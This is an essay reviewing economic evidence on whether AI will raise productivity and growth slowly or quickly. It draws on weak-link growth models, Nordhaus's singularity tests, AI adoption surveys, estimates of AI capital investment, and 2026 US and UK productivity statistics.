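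Charles Jones and his Stanford colleague Christopher Tonetti call these steps weak links. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, treat the economy as a long list of tasks and use σ for how easily more of one task makes up for less of another. When σ is below 1, every task is essential. If AI becomes infinitely good at tasks that account for a share s of costs, output is multiplied by

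(1/(1−s))^(σ/(1−σ))

With s = 0.8 and σ = 0.5 this gives five, the same answer as for the biology project. Jones and Tonetti prefer σ = 0.3, which gives only about two. Software accounts for about 2 per cent of American GDP, so infinitely productive software would raise GDP by 2 per cent at most if σ is 0.5 or lower. Making half of all labour, which earns about a third of GDP, infinitely productive would raise output by less than a fifth. These figures are probably too low even if the assumed σ is right, because they hold the output of all other tasks fixed, when some of the displaced workers would surely move into those tasks.

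Jones and Tonetti also simulate the future, with automation speeding up production and research together. In one case, machines gain on people, task by task, by 3.6 percentage points a year, the rate Jones and Tonetti estimate for American private business since 1950. Growth rises from 2 per cent a year to 2.5 per cent by 2075. In the other case, machines gain by 9.5 points a year across the whole economy, as they have in the computer industry. Growth passes 6 per cent by 2030 and approaches 10 per cent by 2040, and income becomes infinite before 2060. If people must always do 3 per cent of tasks, however, growth eventually falls back towards 0.5 per cent, the assumed rate at which people improve.

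Both cases use the same σ and a λ/β of one third. Whether growth is slow or explosive depends entirely on how fast machines improve, which is the hardest number to measure. Jones and Tonetti estimated past automation by asking ChatGPT which tasks machines had taken over and when, a measurement they call "heroic". If the true pace was half what ChatGPT reported, their minimum estimate of the machines' advantage in private business falls from 3.6 points a year to 0.1.

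In *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, Coey (2026) attributes most of the disagreement to economists' belief in weak links, but the simulations suggest that the expected speed of automation matters at least as much. Bayesian Investor makes this explicit in *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), a blog post responding to a talk by Jones. The post puts growth in Jones's fastest case at 13 per cent by 2040, higher than in the March draft, but Bayesian Investor expects at least 30 per cent because automation will come sooner. Davidson and his co-authors likewise find that bottlenecks do not prevent an explosion if automation advances fast enough.

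Trammell doubts that work divides neatly into tasks. In the Epoch AI interview he repeated an example from Pamela Mishkin, a researcher at OpenAI. She had to explain an argument to him in an email and then discuss it on a video call. An AI might have written a better email, but she would have had to study its wording before the call, so it was quicker to write the email herself. An AI would save her no time unless it could do both jobs, and then it would save all of it. If much work is like this, the gains from AI will come later and more suddenly than a count of automated tasks suggests.

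### Nordhaus's tests

In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2015), William Nordhaus, who won the 2018 Nobel prize in economics, looked for signs of a singularity in ordinary economic statistics. He argued that the main question is how easily computing can replace other inputs. If it replaces them easily, productivity growth should speed up, capital's share of income should rise towards 100 per cent, and computers and software should make up a rapidly growing share of capital. He concluded that a singularity was not near. He published a revised version in 2021. According to a commenter in an Effective Altruism Forum discussion, *Are we approaching the singularity?*, five of the seven tests in that version failed, and the other two pointed to a singularity more than a century away.

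Trammell and Korinek report in the September 2025 revision of their review that extending Nordhaus's tests to 2025 does not change his conclusions. Growth was not accelerating, and capital's share of income had risen only modestly, for reasons that need not involve AI. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity*, which builds on Nordhaus's tests, reported "no decisive evidence of transformation" as of 1 July 2026.

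Nordhaus's tests are good evidence that machines are not already replacing labour across the economy, because that would raise capital's share of income. They are much weaker evidence about a feedback that begins inside AI research. American spending on information-processing equipment was less than 2 per cent of GDP in 2024, and as Crafts showed for early steam, even dramatic progress in a small part of the economy barely changes the national figures. Trammell and Korinek point out that if growth accelerates through research, the statistics should give little warning. The tests therefore do not refute this account, but as with the J-curve, flat figures do not support it either.

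## Where the slow and fast views part, and the evidence on each point

People who expect AI's gains to come slowly and people who expect them soon often accept the same history. They disagree about how quickly firms will adopt AI, how long firms need to reorganise around it, how much a young technology can add to national growth, and how soon progress in research raises output. Most of the evidence on these points dates from 2026, after Crafts's death.

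### How fast AI is spreading

The simplest reason to expect AI to spread faster than steam or electricity is that office workers can use it by opening a web page on the computers they already have. A mill owner who wanted steam power had to buy an engine and house it.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, make a well-known case for the slow view in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They distinguish between inventing AI methods, building useful products, and the spread of those products through the economy. Methods may improve within months, but they argue that products spread only as fast as people and organisations change their habits, which takes decades. Bailey, who takes a similar view, said in his May 2026 speech that a new AI model now lasts only three or four months before another replaces it.

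Results from American surveys vary widely depending on the question asked. The table uses Census Bureau figures reported in Lichtenberg's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (2026) and figures that the economists Alexander Bick and Adam Blandin gave in the Brookings podcast *Why is the U.S. outpacing European countries in AI adoption?* (2026).

| Group | Use of AI | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Firms | To produce goods or services | 7% |
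| Workplaces | In any business function | 25% |
| Workers | Generative AI for their job | 43% |
| Computing and publishing firms | In any business function | Over 60% |

The Census figure of 25 per cent gives every workplace equal weight regardless of size, and large workplaces are further ahead. More than half of those with over 250 employees expect to be using AI within six months, while growth in AI use has slowed among those with fewer than ten.

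People who use AI at work also tend to use it for only a small part of the week. In Bick and Blandin's survey, they spend a little over three hours a week on it and think it saves them almost two. If 43 per cent of workers use AI and a working week is 40 hours, AI is used for about 3 per cent of all working time and saves about 2 per cent. Even if workers turned every saved minute into extra output, productivity would be only about 2 per cent higher than without AI.

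AI use is still growing. About 28 per cent of workplaces expect to use AI six months from now, roughly three percentage points more than today. Their forecast six months ago was too low, by 2.3 points. If use grows by three points every six months, half of American workplaces would use AI in about four years. If it grows by five and a half points, to allow for the earlier underestimate, that would take a little over two years. It took electric motors about three decades to take over American factories, so the fast view looks right about access to AI, though the slow view is right, so far, that AI has changed little of the working week.

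### Whether AI can do the reorganising

Electricity's largest gains came after firms had rebuilt their factories. In the Brookings podcast, Blandin compared AI with electricity and suggested that much of the present gain comes from using AI within existing ways of working. Management already seems to affect how many workers use it. In the United States, 43 per cent of workers use generative AI, compared with 32 per cent in six European countries. American firms more often encourage workers to use AI and supply the tools. This, together with differences in the kinds of workers and firms, accounts for most of the gap.

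Bailey added the example of Sheffield, where the early innovations of the nineteenth century at first created more work for the traditional craft trades. A new technology can make an old way of working more profitable for a while, and so delay its replacement. A firm that uses AI to write twice as many reports may likewise be prolonging an old way of working.

The best reply to the slow view is that AI can do some of the reorganising itself. Unlike a steam engine, which couldn't redesign a mill, an AI system can rewrite the software that a business runs on. Firms keep old software for the same reason they kept the overhead shafts in steam-powered factories, which is that replacing it costs too much.

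Rewriting old software cheaply would remove that cause of delay. But rewriting software is easier to automate than most kinds of reorganisation, because engineers can use the old program to see what the new one must do, then run both and compare the results. A hospital redesigning its admissions has no such example to copy, and it also needs the agreement of staff who may lose by the change.

There is little sign yet of a wider transformation. Lichtenberg's *Goldman finds ‘no meaningful relationship between AI and productivity’* (2026) describes a Goldman Sachs analysis that found no link across the whole economy, but gains of about 30 per cent in two specific uses. One would expect this if AI works well on particular tasks but most firms have not yet reorganised their work around it. However, Productivity Lab's *Q1 2026* reported early signs of benefit at the few large firms outside the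 technology sector that lead in using AI.

### AI's weight in the economy

Crafts explained steam's small early effect by its small share of national income. The same formula gives a rough figure for AI, but it requires the share of income that goes to owners of AI capital. The available figures do not give that share directly, so the calculation has to start from investment. Lichtenberg reports that Goldman's economists put American investment in AI hardware at $697 billion above its 2022 level, an increase equal to 2.1 per cent of GDP.

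Suppose that firms owned no AI hardware before 2023, that investment rose to its present level in four equal yearly steps, and that hardware loses a quarter of its value each year. The stock then grows from 2.7 per cent of GDP at the end of 2025 to 4.1 per cent at the end of 2026, an increase of 54 per cent. Suppose also that owners must earn 35 per cent of the hardware's value each year, 25 to cover the loss of value and 10 as a return. On an average stock of 3.4 per cent of GDP, that is 1.2 per cent of national income. Hours worked are barely growing, so:

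capital deepening ≈ 0.012 × 54 ≈ 0.6 percentage points a year

AI's contribution is about thirty times what steam added in 1800–30, and not far below ICT's total for 1974–90. Early steam was missing from the figures because it added so little. By Crafts's own method, AI's contribution is already too large for that explanation to apply.

However, the estimate rests on weak assumptions. Firms owned some AI hardware before 2023, so the true growth rate is lower. The formula also assumes that owners earn the return they need, so an idle data centre counts as much as a busy one. The estimate would be higher if it included improvements in what a dollar of hardware can do and the falling cost of supplying the technology, which is the second half of Crafts's formula.

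The 0.6-point contribution also depends on investment continuing to rise. If investment stayed at 2.1 per cent of GDP, the capital stock would grow more slowly, and the contribution would fall to about 0.4 points in 2027 and 0.2 by 2029. Lichtenberg thinks AI looks, for now, more like a boom in capital spending than a revolution in productivity. The calculation fits that description, since all 0.6 points come from giving workers more equipment rather than from using it better.

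### What the productivity figures show

American output per hour in businesses outside farming grew by 2.1 per cent a year between the end of 2019 and the middle of 2026, according to official figures in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026). That is faster than the 1.5 per cent of the previous business cycle but no faster than the average since 1947. The 0.6-point increase matches the rough estimate for AI hardware, but probably by coincidence, because the period begins three years before ChatGPT's release.

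Productivity growth in a single quarter can mislead. US productivity grew at an annual rate of 3.6 per cent in the third quarter of 2026, after 0.8 and 1.4 per cent in the two quarters before, according to Newsroom America's *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (2026). Over the year to that quarter it rose 2.1 per cent, according to BLS's *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*. The case for a revival had looked stronger earlier in 2026, when Productivity Lab put trend growth at 2.5 per cent, the best since the ICT boom of 1997–2005, although it described AI adoption as still limited.

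Comparing industries is a better way to look for AI's part in the productivity pickup. Çakır Melek and Miller (2026), of the Federal Reserve Bank of Kansas City, found in *A New U.S. Productivity Chapter?* that industries using more AI had faster productivity growth. But a small group of industries accounted for most of the pickup since late 2022, and AI adoption explained little of it.

Bick and Blandin, with three co-authors, compared industries across countries, allowing for each industry's usual growth and for national trends. They told Brookings that industries with AI adoption 10 percentage points higher had 2 to 5 percentage points more total productivity growth since 2022. Bick warned against applying this to a whole economy. With 43 per cent of American workers using AI, it would imply a gain of 9 to 21 per cent, but three and a half years of growth at 2.5 per cent a year adds up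 to only about 9 per cent from all causes. Well-run industries may also adopt AI early and grow faster for other reasons. The finding is still more encouraging than the national totals, and it is consistent with randomised trials in which coders, consultants and customer service agents worked faster with AI.

The American figures also bear on Crafts's argument about wages. Over the year to the second quarter of 2026, output per hour rose by 2.2 per cent while hourly pay, after inflation, fell by 0.1 per cent. Labour's share of business output was 52.8 per cent, the lowest since the BLS series began in 1947. Crafts attributed slow wage growth to slow productivity growth, but that doesn't fit a year in which productivity grew at its normal rate. One year of high inflation could produce the same result without AI, but these figures are not evidence that productivity gains reach workers automatically.

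### A British revival and its measurement

Britain's Office for National Statistics used to rely on a household survey that increasingly overestimated hours worked, and so underestimated growth in output per hour. Taylor (2026), in *Introducing our improved measure of productivity*, explains that a new method raises the estimate of average growth between 2009 and 2019 from 0.7 to 1.3 per cent a year. By this method, output per hour rose by 2.5 per cent in the year to the third quarter of 2026.

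Part of that apparently sharp acceleration came from a fall in hours. McKeogh and Ortega-Argiles, in *Q3 2026*, divide the increase into a 2.0 per cent rise in output and a 0.5 per cent fall in hours worked. They also report that output per hour was 8.8 per cent above its 2019 level, which works out at roughly 1.2 per cent a year. Since 2019, then, British productivity has grown no faster than in the decade before.

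The recent improvement seems real. Using tax records, Barbas, Valero and Van Reenen (2026), in *UK national productivity trends*, found that output per worker rose by 2.8 per cent between the third quarter of 2024 and the second quarter of 2026. With the old survey, they found a rise of only 0.3 per cent. Pittaway and Hunsaker (2026), in *The Macroeconomic Policy Outlook*, also used tax records. They put annual growth in output per hour at 1.1 per cent between mid-2024 and mid-2026, following an annual fall of 0.7 per cent in the two years before that. Some of the improvement may therefore be a recovery from the earlier fall.

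In August 2026 the Bank of England's staff blog, Bank Underground, published Batten's *Is artificial intelligence making us more productive?*, which looks directly for AI's effect in these figures. It cites Crafts's 2021 article and tests for the pattern of the ICT boom, in which the industries that made the technology gained first and those that used it gained later. Batten compared each industry's contribution to growth in output per hour in 2010–19 with its contribution in 2023–25. The contribution of computer programming and consultancy rose from 0.01 to 0.10 percentage points a year, and that of information services, which include cloud computing, rose from below zero to 0.06 points. She left telecommunications out of this comparison because statisticians' adjustments for faster broadband had inflated its earlier contribution.

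The evidence for industries that use AI is weaker. Office and business services, which do a lot of work that AI could automate, went from reducing growth to adding to it. Finance, a heavy user of AI, reduced growth. Across all the industries, those with higher adoption tended to improve more, but adoption explained only about 10 per cent of the differences. If there were no true relationship, chance would produce one at least this strong about 6.5 per cent of the time. Those two numbers imply a sample of only about 34 industries.

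Batten presents the result as a correlation. Her industry figures almost certainly rest on the old, faulty estimates of hours, because the new British method so far covers only the economy as a whole. Her results fit the early stage of Crafts's pattern, but they would also fit software firms having a few good years for reasons that had little to do with AI.

### From research to output

AI's progress at research tasks is easier to see than its effect on output. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures how long a skilled person would need for tasks that an AI completes half the time. In March 2025 this length was about an hour, and METR found that it had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Newer models manage longer tasks. Most of the tasks involve software, so the measure is a poor guide to research that needs a laboratory.

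Batten treats AI as both a general-purpose technology and a method of invention, because it already helps researchers. Batten counts ICT as the only earlier technology to have been both. The comparison is a reason for some restraint about AI's effect on growth, since a technology can be both and still raise growth only temporarily. On Crafts's figures, ICT's largest contribution faded after about ten years.

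Someone also has to turn a discovery into a product, manufacture it and persuade customers to change what they do. Bailey gave the example of Henry Bessemer, who found a way to make cheap steel. His first experiment succeeded with ore that contained no phosphorus, but the process failed with ore that contained it, and he had to find out why. Hardly anyone wanted to buy a licence, so he went to Sheffield to make the steel himself, and it reached the market in 1858.

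Bailey thought that AI which learns by trial and error could get through much of this sequence faster, at lower cost and with less human help. That is plausible for the planning and some of the testing, but less so for winning over reluctant buyers, who held Bessemer up after he had solved the technical problem.

The delay between invention and use is shortest in AI research, where a laboratory can put a better training method into its next model within months, so the fast view relies heavily on research that feeds back into AI. In the rest of the economy, the gains from better models still depend on firms using them, and those firms now use AI for about 3 per cent of working time.

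### When to start counting

Whether AI's gains are late depends on the starting date. Researchers founded the field at a Dartmouth College workshop in 1956. In 2012 a neural network won a major image-recognition contest by a wide margin and set off the boom in deep learning, and ChatGPT followed in 2022. Counted from 1956, the lag has already lasted seventy years, longer than electricity's and almost as long as steam's. From 2012 it has lasted fourteen years, and from 2022 only four. A forty-year lag like electricity's would end in 1996, 2052 or 2062.

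The year 1956 is a poor starting point for measuring AI's lag, because the Dartmouth workshop held that year produced no practical technology. Crafts measured steam's lag from Watt's patent, more than half a century after Newcomen's engine began pumping water out of mines, so he started with the version that could eventually spread beyond one use. ChatGPT is the closest equivalent for AI, but Crafts already described AI as early in its life in 2021, so his own forecast must start before ChatGPT. With either of these later starting points, weak productivity figures in 2026 do not show that AI's gains are late. A strong year would not show that Crafts was right about a shorter lag either, because a boom in data centres could raise productivity before firms had learned to use AI well.

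Two forecasts of AI's effect on productivity growth, compared by the Canadian bank BMO, differ by a factor of about ten. The Congressional Budget Office assumes that generative AI will add about 0.1 percentage points a year to American TFP growth over the next decade, leaving output 1 per cent higher by 2036. Anthropic's researchers estimated in November 2025 that it could add 1.8 points a year to labour productivity growth, and lowered this to between 1.0 and 1.2 points in early 2026. The two measures differ slightly, because labour productivity also rises when workers get more equipment. Anthropic also has an obvious interest in a high number. Its revised estimate is below the 1.79 points that Crafts found for ICT at its peak.
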